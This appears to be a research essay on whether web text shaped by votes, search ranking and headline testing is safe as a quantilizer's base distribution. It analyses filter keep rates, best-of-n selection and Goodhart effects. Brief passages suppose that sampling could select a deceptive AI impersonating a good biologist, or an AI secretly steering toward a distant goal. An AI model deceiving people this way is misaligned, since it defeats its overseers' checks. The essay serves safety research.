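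### How lasting the damage was

The researchers tried to repair the junk-trained Llama by increasing its instruction training tenfold, to 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but it recovered only partly. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on science questions, 9 points below it on long texts, and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Junk training had lowered the science score by about 20 points, so the repair recovered hardly any of that loss, though it recovered more than half of the loss on long texts. Further training on ordinary web pages helped less.

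Asking the model to criticise and correct its own answers increased its error rate. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini instead, the model skipped its reasoning roughly as rarely as the original.

Lowering the learning rate in the original training worked much better. This rate controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, and cutting it to a tenth of its usual value removed most of the decline. The damage from training on the posts therefore depends a lot on the learning rate.

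These results are difficult to apply to ordinary corpora because Xing and colleagues took finished models and trained them on nothing but tweets, three times over. A normal corpus mixes short posts with trillions of tokens of other text from the beginning, and most of the pages that search and headline testing affect are long articles. The study shows that a count of reactions can predict how a text affects a model, even without any analysis of the words, but it doesn't show that training on normal web corpora has harmed models in this way.

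### One model for each kind of text

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models from scratch on separate kinds of web page, called registers. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens, usually from a single register of the HPLT collection. The paper averaged the results over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
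|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion combined | 47.5% |
| Unselected mix of all registers | 45.7% |
| Opinion, such as reviews and opinion blogs | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Adverts came third from the bottom. After only 2 billion tokens, each model scored between 32% and 36%, so the remaining 98 billion tokens of adverts improved the score by about 6 points. The same amount of unselected web text improved it by nearly 12, about twice as much.

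The low result for training on news alone is more surprising, because news sites supplied much of OpenWebText and news was one of the main kinds of text that Reddit users promoted. Opinion did well, particularly on questions about social situations and common sense, and adding it to instructions and descriptions raised the average score from 46.6% to 47.5%. Models apparently learn something from people's writing about their own experiences that they don't learn from encyclopedic text, although GPT-3's filter gave this personal writing lower scores.

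These results are weak evidence on whether attention optimization harms a model. The register labels group honest reviews with those written for commission. The tests also mainly cover science, general knowledge and common sense, so they would miss a change in what a model recommends people do. A register that makes a poor corpus alone might still be useful in a mixture. To find out, someone would have to remove only the adverts from a corpus, which Myntti and colleagues didn't do.

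Choosing training data to raise test scores may increase the share of optimized text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats to predict which mixture would do best on two common tests. The predicted best mixture had half as many product pages and no spam, but it raised tutorials from 3.6% of the corpus to 20.3%. Combined with a similar change in topics, it improved average accuracy over nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. A developer who adopted these changes would get a better model by these measures, but would also train it on several times as much of a format that content farms produce in bulk.

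### The missing experiment

A direct test of an engagement threshold would need two corpora alike in topic and size, one from pages above the threshold and one from pages below. The comparison of popular and ignored tweets comes closest, but it didn't match topics, and it used short posts and already pretrained models.

The materials for a better test exist. OpenWebText2's raw version includes both the linked pages that passed the 3-karma rule and those that failed it. Wettig and colleagues have published the classifiers that a researcher would need to match the pages by topic and format. The steps might be:

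1. Remove near-duplicates from the whole collection.
2. Divide it into pages above and below 3 karma.
3. Match the two groups by topic, format, length and date, and by website where possible.
4. Train the same kind of model from scratch on each group, several times over to measure the effect of chance.
5. Compare the models' test scores, and also the plans they produce when asked how to do ordinary things.

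The last comparison matters most for a quantilizer. If the model trained on successful pages suggested fake discounts more often than the other model, the bicycle shop's owner would have a reason to avoid the karma rule, regardless of test scores. If the plans were similar, a threshold of 3 karma would look fairly harmless, and a researcher could repeat the test at 100 or 1,000.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would measure only the effect of selection, because whatever both groups of writers had already learned about winning attention would appear in both corpora and cancel out.

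## How much selection this adds up to, and what it does to a quantilizer's guarantee

Nobody has run that experiment, so the actual effect of an engagement threshold on a model's plans is unknown. The largest effect a filter could have is easier to work out, because the calculation is nearly the same as the one behind the quantilizer's safety guarantee.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Taylor proved the guarantee, and Carey restated and extended it. As before, γ(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution. If Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then for every action

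Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let C(a) be the action's hidden cost. Suppose it is never negative and averages k under the base distribution. Then

average hidden cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)C(a)/q = k/q.

In the bicycle shop example, suppose the sabotage plan would do £20,000 of damage and the other 999 plans would do none. The shopkeepers would then do £20 of damage on average. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks sabotage once in a hundred times, so its average is £200, which equals the limit k/q. It reaches the limit only because all the hidden cost is in the top tenth of the ranking. If harmful plans were equally common throughout the ranking, the quantilizer's average would stay at £20.

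Taylor also proved that a designer who knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average can't get a better guarantee from any other strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. But the guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **No hidden benefits.** Carey extends the result to actions with hidden benefits worth up to c, and the bound rises to k/q + (1 − q)c/q. If some plans have hidden benefits of up to £5, the limit in the example becomes £245. Those benefits may have masked some of the harm in the £20 average, and the quantilizer may never choose the plans that have them.
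- **A limit on benefits.** If hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.
- **No new actions.** If a system takes an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability, k says nothing about how costly that action is, and the possible harm has no limit.

A quantilizer can still do well without the guarantee. In Carey's experiments, it clearly beat imitation in only one task, which involved a hopping robot, even though only the pinball game met the guarantee's conditions.

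The guarantee also covers only one choice. If a system quantilizes three decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the method to a series of decisions by having the system choose a single rule that covers every situation.

Someone still has to explain why k should be small. Carey's argument that demonstrations can fill gaps in the instructions works best when the same person writes the goal and demonstrates the task. With web text, the shop's owner writes the goal and strangers provide the demonstrations. An owner who would never advertise a fake discount might not think to forbid fake discounts, and the strangers might advertise them routinely.

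### The same calculation for a filter

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x before filtering, and s(x) the chance that the filter keeps it. The keep rate r is the average of s(x) over all the text. After filtering, the probability of x is

p(x)s(x)/r ≤ p(x)/r,

because s(x) can't exceed 1. So a filter makes no text more than 1/r times as likely, just as a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. If a model reproduces the filtered text perfectly and a quantilizer uses it as a base distribution, the two factors multiply. Relative to the unfiltered text, average hidden cost is at most k/(rq), where k is now the average in the unfiltered text.

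Taking base-2 logarithms converts the selection factors to bits, which can be added. The Pile's classifier would have kept 6.0% of pages at GPT-3's setting, which is 4.1 bits of selection. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 adds 3.3 bits. The total is 7.4 bits, or a factor of about 167.

| Filter | Keep rate | Bits | Largest increase | Largest increase with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan's model-based filter | 68% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 15 |
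| 3-karma rule, among posted links | about 33% | 1.6 | 3 | 30 |
| The Pile's classifier, α = 3 | 23.9% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 42 |
| DCLM's classifier | 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| The Pile's classifier, α = 9 | 6.0% | 4.1 | 17 | 167 |
| GPT-3's filter | about 1.3% | 6.3 | 77 | 770 |

The keep rates in the table are shares of different starting collections, so they can't be used to rank the corpora. DCLM's 10%, for example, is a share of pages that had already been heavily cleaned. The bits from successive steps of a pipeline can be added only if each keep rate is a share of what the previous step left.

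The last two columns are worst cases. GPT-3's filter made pages with a perfect score about 77 times as common, but pages scoring 0.5 only about twice as common, and pages scoring 0 about a seventh as common. What happens to the average hidden cost depends on which pages carry it:

average after filtering = k × (share of the hidden cost that passes)/(share of the text that passes).

FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 15% of text overall, so in the worst case it would multiply the average hidden cost by 6.7. But it kept only about 5% of the text on product pages. If all the hidden cost came from those pages, the average would fall to about a third of k. If it all came from tutorials, of which 28% passed, the average would nearly double. So a filter can make the base distribution safer, and one that removes scams probably does. A designer can't tell from the keep rate alone whether a filter has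 raised or lowered the average cost.

### Average and worst-case change

Headline tests also select, usually by picking the best of a few versions. Suppose an editor writes four headlines and the one with the highest score wins. For the best of n independent samples, researchers often measure the change with the KL divergence, using the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this gives 0.64 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or 0.92 bits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper limit, and is nearly exact if ties are rare and the same sample seldom comes up twice. In the paper's counterexample, the only two possible outputs are equally likely and one is better. Picking the best of four then gives a divergence of 0.46 nats instead of 0.64. The divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats (1 bit)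 however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact for scores on a continuous scale if no two outputs share a score.

The 0.92 bits can't be added to the bits in the table, because KL divergence is an average and the guarantee depends on the worst case. If a headline beats a fraction u of all the headlines the editor might write, picking the best of four makes it 4u³ times as likely. The median headline becomes half as likely and the best becomes four times as likely, so the worst case is 2 bits. For a filter that keeps or drops each text, the average and the worst case are the same.

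The difference matters a great deal when harm is rare but severe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. It proves that a system can raise the average of such a quantity to any level while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem is about reward, but the same mathematics applies to hidden harm.

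Suppose an action would cause £10 million of damage and people take it once in a million decisions, which adds £10 to their average hidden cost per decision. If a system takes it once in a thousand decisions, the action adds £10,000 instead, though the system's KL divergence from the people is less than a hundredth of a bit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take the action at most ten times as often as people do, so the action could add at most £100. A small KL penalty therefore doesn't provide the quantilizer's guarantee.

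### The keep rate for one prompt

A quantilizer doesn't choose among all the text on the web. It gets a prompt, such as a request for a plan to sell more bicycles, and chooses among texts that could follow. For a prompt c, the filtered probability is

p(x | c)s(x)/r(c),

where r(c) is the keep rate among texts that fit the prompt. The worst-case factor is then 1/r(c), which may be much larger or smaller than 1/r.

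A filter that selects only by topic gives every text on a given topic the same chance of survival, so s(x) equals r(c) and the two cancel. Such a filter might remove 99% of pages about cycling and still leave the proportions of good and bad cycling advice unchanged, apart from random variation due to the smaller sample. The model would be worse at predicting text about cycling, but the filter would not weaken the guarantee.

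Real filters also select within topics. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept 28% of tutorials, so the worst-case factor for a prompt that calls for a tutorial is about 3.6. It kept only 5% of product pages, so the factor for a prompt that calls for the text of a product page is 20. The filter's overall factor is 6.7, but the shop's owner wants help with selling, so 20 may be the relevant figure.

These are still only rough guides, because format is much broader than a prompt and a model doesn't learn about each prompt separately. If few texts fit a prompt, the model relies on what it learned from other texts, which the calculation ignores.

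### Selecting twice on the same score

Suppose a developer keeps the 6% of texts that readers are most likely to approve of, and a quantilizer then picks from the top 10% of the model's plans, also ranked by likely approval. The top 10% of that 6% is the top 0.6% of the original text, so a quantilizer set to q = 0.1 in effect has q = 0.006.

The second selection also tends to improve quality less than the first. Write

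score = quality + noise,

where noise is anything that raises the score without making the text better, such as a lucky early vote or a catchy promise. Imagine 1,000 pages, half of them good and half poor. A good page gets 10 votes and a poor one gets none. Independently of quality, one page in 50 has a lucky moment on the front page and gets 100 extra votes.

| Selection | Pages left | Good pages |
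|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% |
| Keep pages with at least 10 votes | 510 | 98% |
| Then keep the 20 with the most votes | 20 | 50% |

The first pass removes nearly all the poor pages. The second keeps only the lucky pages, half of which are poor, so the entire gain disappears. If the second pass used new votes, with luck unrelated to the first round, about 99% of the final 20 pages would be good.

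Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If noise is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and very high quality is much rarer than very large noise, average quality returns to its original level as the threshold rises. If noise is sufficiently thin-tailed and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving quality.

Each further round of selection adds less quality. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and independent noise, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the top tenth by score raises average quality by 1.24. Keeping the top tenth of those by the same score raises it by only another 0.64, and raises average noise by the same amount. Using a new score with independent noise for the second round would raise quality by about 0.8 instead.

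Which case applies depends on the score. Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, on 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Its scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests thin-tailed errors. By contrast, most Reddit posts stay at a score of 2 or below, while a few reach many thousands. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in appeal, and the theorem assumes that noise is independent of quality, which is doubtful. Like the experiments with early votes, the theorem is a better argument against keeping only the highest-scoring posts than against a threshold of 3 karma.

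Selection can also repeat from one generation of models to the next. Image generators often offer a user four pictures, and the user publishes a favourite, which may end up in the next model's training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). If users pick one of K samples, each round multiplies any sample's probability by less than K. With K = 4, five rounds could therefore multiply a probability by almost 1,024 (10 bits), though each round adds less than 2 bits.

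In their analysis, the gain in each round is at least proportional to how much the samples still vary in appeal. If each model trains only on the previous one's selected output, this variation shrinks to zero and only the most appealing kind of sample remains. Mixing in real data in every round keeps the models within a limited distance of the original distribution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that users' tastes stay fixed. When tastes and models influence each other, tastes can drift too, so later rounds may select for something the first users didn't want.

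### Why adaptation escapes the bound

All these limits assume that a filter chooses among texts that already exist. Let p(x) be the probability of a text before writers know what search engines or readers reward, and p′(x) its probability after they learn this. Nothing limits the ratio p′(x)/p(x).

Suppose that, before search engines, one headphone review in a million began with several paragraphs on how to choose headphones, and that one in five now does. Such reviews have become 200,000 times as common, a change that would take nearly 18 bits of selection, but a developer who keeps every page records no selection. In the extreme case, nobody would have written the page without the reward, so p(x) is zero. Carey's theorem then rules out any bound, because an average over unrewarded writing contains no information about how harmful such a page might be.

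Adapted pages needn't be harmful, but the designer can't use trust in ordinary people as a reason to trust them.

In principle, a designer could avoid both problems by estimating k from the trained model itself. The guarantee holds for any base distribution, whatever its history, as long as k is the average hidden cost under that distribution. The designer could sample plans from the model, have people check them, and use the result for k. The guarantee could then be calculated without the keep rate or the writers' motives.

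The difficulty is that someone would have to check so many plans. If 3,000 sampled plans contain no disaster, the designer can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about one in 1,000. After quantilizing with q = 0.1, the rate could still be almost one in 100. The checkers would also have to recognise disastrous plans. Trusting ordinary behaviour was attractive because it seemed to make most of this work unnecessary.

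### Weighting the text that survives

If a developer knows each text's chance of survival, the obvious repair is to give each surviving text a weight of 1/s(x) in training. A page with a 10% chance of being kept then counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar pages that the filter probably removed. Since

(p(x)s(x)/r) × (1/s(x)) = p(x)/r,

the weighted text has the original proportions.

This works for GPT-3's filter in theory, because even a page with a score of 0 has one chance in 512 of surviving. In practice, the weights would be very large. If half of all pages scored 1 and half scored 0, fewer than 2,000 of every million surviving pages would have scored 0, and each of those would have to count 512 times. Training would repeat those few pages without restoring the variety of the pages that were filtered out.

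A fixed cut-off is worse, because s(x) is zero for every page below it and reweighting can't restore pages that were removed. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the same condition for training in general, that reweighting is valid only if the desired distribution gives no probability to outputs that the available data could never contain. The paper also shows that training a model to imitate only successful examples raises a lower bound on its expected reward, so filtering followed by imitation is already a mild form of training for reward.

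For the 3-karma rule, the simplest remedy is OpenWebText2's raw version, which still contains the pages that failed. Neither remedy can undo adaptation.

### Labels instead of filters

Developers can also keep all the text and tell the model how each piece scored. The model then learns a separate distribution for each label, and mixing the labels in their original proportions gives back the unfiltered distribution:

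p(x) = Σ P(label) × p(x | label).

A quantilizer's designer could use this mixture as the base distribution, or ask only for text with a certain label. The keep rate is 100%, so the filter's factor disappears.

*StarCoder* (2023), a report on a model for writing code, describes placing an engagement score, the project's number of GitHub stars, before the code. The star counts were grouped into five ranges, from zero to over 1,000. The developers included them only a fifth of the time, so that the model would also work without them. *Seed-Coder* (2025) instead describes using stars as a filter. For records of changes to code, its developers took only projects that had at least 100 stars and met minimum levels of other activity. A model trained on those records has no examples of how people change code in unpopular projects.

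Korbak and colleagues tried both methods in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). For labelling, they marked each sentence or line as good or bad, depending on whether its score reached a threshold, then asked the finished model for good text. For filtering, they removed text that scored below the threshold.

Other researchers have used labels mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinary model's average test score (56.7%) using a third less data. Replacing each domain with a meaningless code worked equally well, so the model apparently benefited from knowing which pages came from the same domain.

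Putting Wikipedia's address before the model's output also made the output several times less toxic than an ordinary model's unprompted text. On one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Models can therefore distinguish good sources from bad ones to some extent, as a designer would need them to.

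The evidence for quality scores as labels is weaker. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that full web addresses sped up training but quality scores did not, and they couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, recorded the scores in steps of a tenth instead of whole numbers. With these finer labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, about the same saving as with web addresses. Combining the two labels brought no further benefit.

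Both teams used FineWeb-Edu, which excludes every page with a rounded score below 3, so their models learned to distinguish good pages from slightly better ones. The experiments don't show what happens when a developer puts the rejected pages back and labels them, which a quantilizer's designer would want to know.

Labels can also make a model worse when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with up to five labels to show which grammar rules applied. They then tested the models without labels:

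| Labels in training | Correct sentences after a 5-token prompt | Correct sentences after a 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 83% |

The models trained with labels relied on them to identify the kind of text, and a short prompt didn't contain enough other clues. Mixing in unlabelled text didn't prevent this, even though it made up half of their training examples. Real languages contain many more clues than these artificial ones, but a designer with a short prompt would still be wise to supply the labels.

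It is also possible to use a label too strongly. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi steer their model with

p(x) × (p(x | label)/p(x))^g,

where p(x) is the model's distribution without a label. With g = 1, this is ordinary sampling with the label. They used g = 1.5, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes labelled text from the rest. The result no longer matches any part of the corpus. If a piece of text is 100 times as likely with the label as without it, g = 1.5 raises the factor to 1,000 before rescaling, so this form of steering adds selection of its own.

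Finally, asking a model for text labeled unpopular would return many failed attempts to be popular, because the label records only how well a text did and not what its author intended. A project with no stars may belong to someone who wanted thousands, and a page that ranks 40th may copy everything on the page that ranks first.

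## Whether such a corpus is still a sample of human behaviour

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn describes a base distribution as a set of outputs "we think are 'normal' or 'unlikely to lead to doom'". These can be different things. Fake discounts may be normal among bicycle shops, while painting the shop orange is unusual but harmless. There are at least three answers to whether a web corpus qualifies:

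- The corpus is human. People wrote the pages and cast the votes, and writing for an audience is ordinary human conduct.
- The corpus is the output of an optimizer. Ranking systems chose what readers saw, writers adapted, and the text that survives over-represents whatever wins attention, including manipulation.
- Human origin is the wrong test. A quantilizer needs a low average hidden cost, and human text that nobody selected also contains fraud and abuse.

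### People wrote the pages

People typed nearly everything in a web corpus, apart from machine-translated and AI-written pages. Their writing is still human behaviour when they adapt it to an audience. A shopkeeper who notices that a plainer sign brings in more customers will repaint the sign, and a good sample of shopkeepers' behaviour would include such changes.

Calculated persuasion is also much older than the web. Claude Hopkins's 1923 manual *Scientific Advertising* describes a brush maker whose some 2,000 door-to-door salesmen offered each housewife a free brush from a case of samples and never asked her to buy. While choosing, she saw others she wanted, and she felt she ought to return the favour. A faithful record of how people sell things has to include such methods.

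Language models also seem to learn fairly well how people write. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) examines whether a model trained only to predict text has in effect learned the distribution of what people say in conversation. One of its measures is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. If the model has learned the distribution, human replies should have about the same perplexity as its own. The paper reports that such models give high probability to human replies, and that further training to follow instructions tends to make a model's output less varied.

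Similar perplexity is necessary but doesn't prove much on its own. If people always answer yes to some question and a model says yes half the time, their answers have the same perplexity under the model as its own, even though the model misrepresents how people answer. A second measure in the paper, which compares the range of human and model replies, would help catch this. Neither measure can show whether the recorded conversations are a fair sample of human behaviour.

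Writing is human behaviour, but the corpus doesn't show how often people do what the texts describe. This is the main weakness of the view that the corpus is human. Jermyn starts from the actions people take and then proposes training a model on the text people write. A thriller writer can describe sabotaging a rival's bicycles without sabotaging anything, and a freelancer at Demand Media could explain how to make butterflies for a cake without ever having made one.

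Attention can create a very large gap between how common something is and how much is written about it. Suppose that ten of 10,000 bicycle shops defraud their customers. About 1% of the honest shops write a page about how they work, which gives 100 pages, and each fraud leads to five news stories, which gives 50 more. Fraud then makes up a third of the pages but only 0.1% of the shops. A model prompted for a shopkeeper's plan can partly correct for this, because a news report about a fraud reads differently from a shopkeeper's own plan. But fraudulent shops also write about themselves, usually as if they were honest.

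The prompt causes a further difficulty. Carey points out in a short forum note that a model like GPT-3 can be seen as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. The reason is that, for a prompt c and a continuation x,

P(x | c) = P(c followed by x)/P(c).

If one text in a billion begins with the prompt, prompting can make a text up to a billion times as likely as it was in human writing as a whole. Trusting human writing in general therefore guarantees almost nothing about the answer to one unusual request. The designer has to trust the people who would write such a text. For a plan to sell more bicycles, these are mostly people trying to sell something.

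Jermyn similarly worries that a prompt describing a good and extremely capable person might produce a biologist whose helpful invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. If the system draws many samples and keeps the best, it might even select the output of a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. This could happen even if humans wrote all the training data, since people write fiction about deceptive AIs.

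### An optimizer chose what survived

Any process that repeatedly produces variants and keeps the ones that score well is an optimizer, even without a plan or a mind. The web does this with pages. Students in ranking contests copied the winning document even when it was off the subject. Twitter's ranking favoured angry political tweets that its users said they didn't want, and BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to write what Facebook's formula rewarded. A page may therefore be common because readers respond to it, whether or not anyone believed it or benefited from it.

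The base distribution is supposed to restrain a quantilizer that ranks plans by sales. If writers have spent twenty years learning what sells, the base distribution has already shifted toward higher sales, and the system starts from plans that are unusually good at getting people to buy, some of them because they deceive.

It is much less certain how far this has gone. The 3-karma rule is fairly mild, a negative word barely changes a headline's chance of winning a test, and open selling makes up only about a tenth of a crawl. Rewards also differ between platforms, as the uneven effect of negative headlines shows. The evidence supports the claim that attention has heavily shaped web text on some subjects, such as product reviews and political posts, but not that all web text is the product of one optimizer with one aim.

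The argument would also apply to behaviour outside the web, unless there is something special about the web. Suppose 1,000 bicycle shops open in the same year and 100 of them use fake discounts. Five years later, 80 of those 100 and 450 of the other 900 are still in business. The share using fake discounts has risen from 10% to 15% without any search engine. A researcher who visited every surviving shop and wrote down what its owner did would still get a sample that customers had selected. No trade is free of such pressure, so there is no unselected baseline to compare the web with, and the useful comparison is with earlier kinds of selection.

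### What the penny papers already did

Publishers chose text by what readers would pay for long before anyone counted clicks. According to the University of Illinois Library's *American Newspapers, 1800-1860*, political and commercial newspapers in American cities sold for six cents in the early nineteenth century, and political parties or government printing contracts often supported the political ones. Benjamin Day founded the *New York Sun* in 1833 and sold it for one cent. Penny papers generally had no patron and depended on advertising, which depended on circulation, so their editors chose whatever would sell the most copies.

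New York's penny papers went through both adaptation and selection in the 1830s. The *Sun* made short police-court reports of arrests for drunkenness, theft and violence popular, and its competitors copied them. As many as 35 penny papers started in the city during the 1830s, but only the *Sun* and the *New York Herald* survived the decade. In 1835 the *Sun* reported that an astronomer had seen blue goats and creatures half man and half bat on the moon. Its circulation nearly doubled before another newspaper exposed the hoax.

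Older partisan papers also began to publish more timely news and rely more on advertising, and country papers printed more local news once city weeklies began competing for their readers. Most newspapers in the 1830s and 1840s were still partisan, but a corpus of American newspapers from 1850 would already contain a good deal of text that was published because something similar had sold well.

By the 1920s advertisers could also measure individual texts. Hopkins describes adverts with coupons that readers cut out and posted, each keyed so the advertiser knew which advert had produced the reply. For one five-dollar article, replies to the original advert cost 85 cents each. A second writer submitted an advert he thought was better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. Replies to a third writer's advert averaged 41 cents over two years. The worst advert cost about 35 times as much per reply as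 the best, a far larger difference than was usual between headlines in the Upworthy tests. Hopkins was promoting his own methods, so he probably picked a striking case.

Mail-order adverts stayed plain despite testing on this scale. They used small type and made no attempt to entertain, because jokes and large letters took up expensive space without bringing in more sales. Hopkins preferred to judge an advert by its cost per customer and refused to treat replies as the final measure, since an advert could attract plenty of people who never bought anything. The choice of what to count may matter more than the counting itself. Many websites earn money from the visit, so they have less reason to care what the visitor does next.

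The web still differs from print in several ways:

- Speed. Hopkins had to wait for the post. The *Washington Post* ended each headline test within about 20 minutes and started some 13 tests a day.
- Measurement. A newsboy's sale counted the whole paper, so an editor had to guess whether a murder or the shipping news had sold it. A website can record each reader's response to each headline.
- Automation. One or two people could write most of an early penny paper, and the *Herald* had 13 editors and reporters by 1845. At Demand Media, an algorithm chose the subjects for thousands of articles and videos a day, and recommender systems now choose separately for each reader.

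Speed and measurement mostly make an old process quicker and more exact, though many more rounds of adaptation can still take writers far from where they started. Automation seems to be the more important change for a base distribution. Someone at the *Sun* had to decide to invent the blue goats, and a different person might have refused. When software picks the subject and, increasingly, writes the article, fewer people have the chance to refuse. Human reluctance was much of the reason human behaviour appealed to quantilizer designers.

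Print also excluded people who can now publish on the web. In 1846 Willis Hodges, a Black New Yorker, wrote to the *Sun* protesting its position on Black suffrage. According to his autobiography, the paper refused to print his letter unless he paid, and told him that the *Sun* shone only for white men. He started his own newspaper the next year. Today he could publish a web page in minutes, and a crawler might copy it even if few people read it.

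### Whether human origin matters at all

The case for ignoring origin is that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on average hidden cost, whoever wrote the text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) observes that training on all available data inevitably brings in unsafe human writing, from toxicity to bias. A heavily filtered corpus could easily be safer than an untouched one, and so could a corpus written by a careful AI system.

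The discussion under Jermyn's post supports the same view. Jermyn had concluded that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. Picking the best of 1,000 samples provides about 10 bits of optimization but takes 1,000 times as much computation, and he thought a larger model might be a better use of it. The reader who worried more about an unsafe training distribution than about the strength of the filtering replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system, not to make generative models safer, in cases where the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering.

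Neither of them mentions votes, search engines or feeds, but their disagreement matters for web text. A designer who raises q from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the limit on average hidden cost. But if adaptation has made the corpus ten times as harmful as the designer believes, the true limit is still five times the one they originally calculated. Studying the corpus would then be a better use of effort than adjusting q.

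A designer still has to find out how much hidden harm the plans do on average, and human origin was supposed to help with that. Shopkeepers have been making plans for centuries, other people have seen the results, and very few of those plans caused a disaster. This record is good evidence about plans that shopkeepers carry out, but much weaker evidence about plans written to rank in search. A designer who drops the human-origin test needs other evidence instead.

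People could check a sample of plans instead, but the number they can read isn't the only limitation. Another reader pointed out that the guarantee relies on hidden harm having an upper bound, and Jermyn replied that he doubted useful bounds exist. If he is right, one plan too rare to appear in the sample could outweigh all the others. People may also misjudge the plans they do check.

A forum discussion about chess illustrates this last point. One commenter imagined an engine that plays only moves some group of people recognise as good. It might still beat all of them, because people can like a move for the wrong reason. Because computers are so much stronger than people, the commenter thought people would misjudge a large share of the moves that both rate highly. A quantilizer built on human ratings might therefore take actions that people approve of without understanding the consequences.

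The researcher who made the proposal replied that people can trust a move they don't understand if they know how it was found, for example by a search through every possible continuation. In the proposed system, the AI would also plan only a short way ahead each time, aiming for a position that its user would rate as good but could reach alone only by luck. The commenter agreed that he had misunderstood this part and no longer worried that the AI would secretly steer towards a distant goal. He added that the method relies heavily on the user's ratings.

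A strong chess engine chooses moves to help its user win, so a misjudged move usually turns out better than expected. Misjudging web text is likely to turn out worse, because a text such as a sales page is written to benefit its writer. Suppose 100 plans for a bicycle shop include 90 honest ones, 8 clumsy frauds and 2 clever frauds. Readers vote down the clumsy frauds, so fraud falls from 10% of the plans to about 2%. But if the designer's checkers are no better at spotting fraud than those readers, they will find none in the remaining 92 plans and report no hidden harm. Selecting text by approval can therefore make a corpus safer while making the remaining harm harder to measure.

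The guarantee doesn't require human authors, but human origin can still be useful evidence. It is stronger evidence when the writers weren't trying to win the approval of people like the checkers, which is a reason to look for text that people produced without a large audience.

### Other sources for a base distribution

| Source | Selection it avoids | Selection it brings | Coverage and consent |
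|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned demonstrations | Votes, search ranking and clicks | Who takes the job, and what they think the client wants | Consent is simple, but every new task costs money |
| Transcripts of ordinary talk | Publication of any kind | Who agrees to a recording, and what they say while it runs | Every speaker has to agree; little about specialised work |
| Private correspondence | A public audience | Whose letters survive or leak | Both sides should agree, and often nobody asks them |
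| Books from before the web | Search engines, feeds and click counts | Publishers, buyers and libraries | Few legal obstacles once copyright ends, but nothing recent |

Commissioned demonstrations come closest to the original idea, since the designer can choose trustworthy people and ask them to do the actual task, but they are expensive. If a plan takes an hour and an hour costs £20, 3,000 plans for running a bicycle shop cost £60,000 and contain little about running a hospital. Demonstrators also adapt to how they are paid, and someone paid by the plan has a reason to write quickly or ask a chatbot.

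Cohen and colleagues discuss a design that works better when demonstrations are limited. The system keeps several models of the demonstrator that fit the records and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put a fake discount at 5%, 1% and 0%, the system uses 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and a person chooses the action the rest of the time. If the system is slow enough to discard models, penalizing an optimizer for straying from this cautious imitator restrains it at least as strongly as penalizing it for straying from the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people on hand could be a significant drawback. The design protects only against errors in predicting the demonstrator, so if the demonstrators were web writers, it would imitate their fake discounts.

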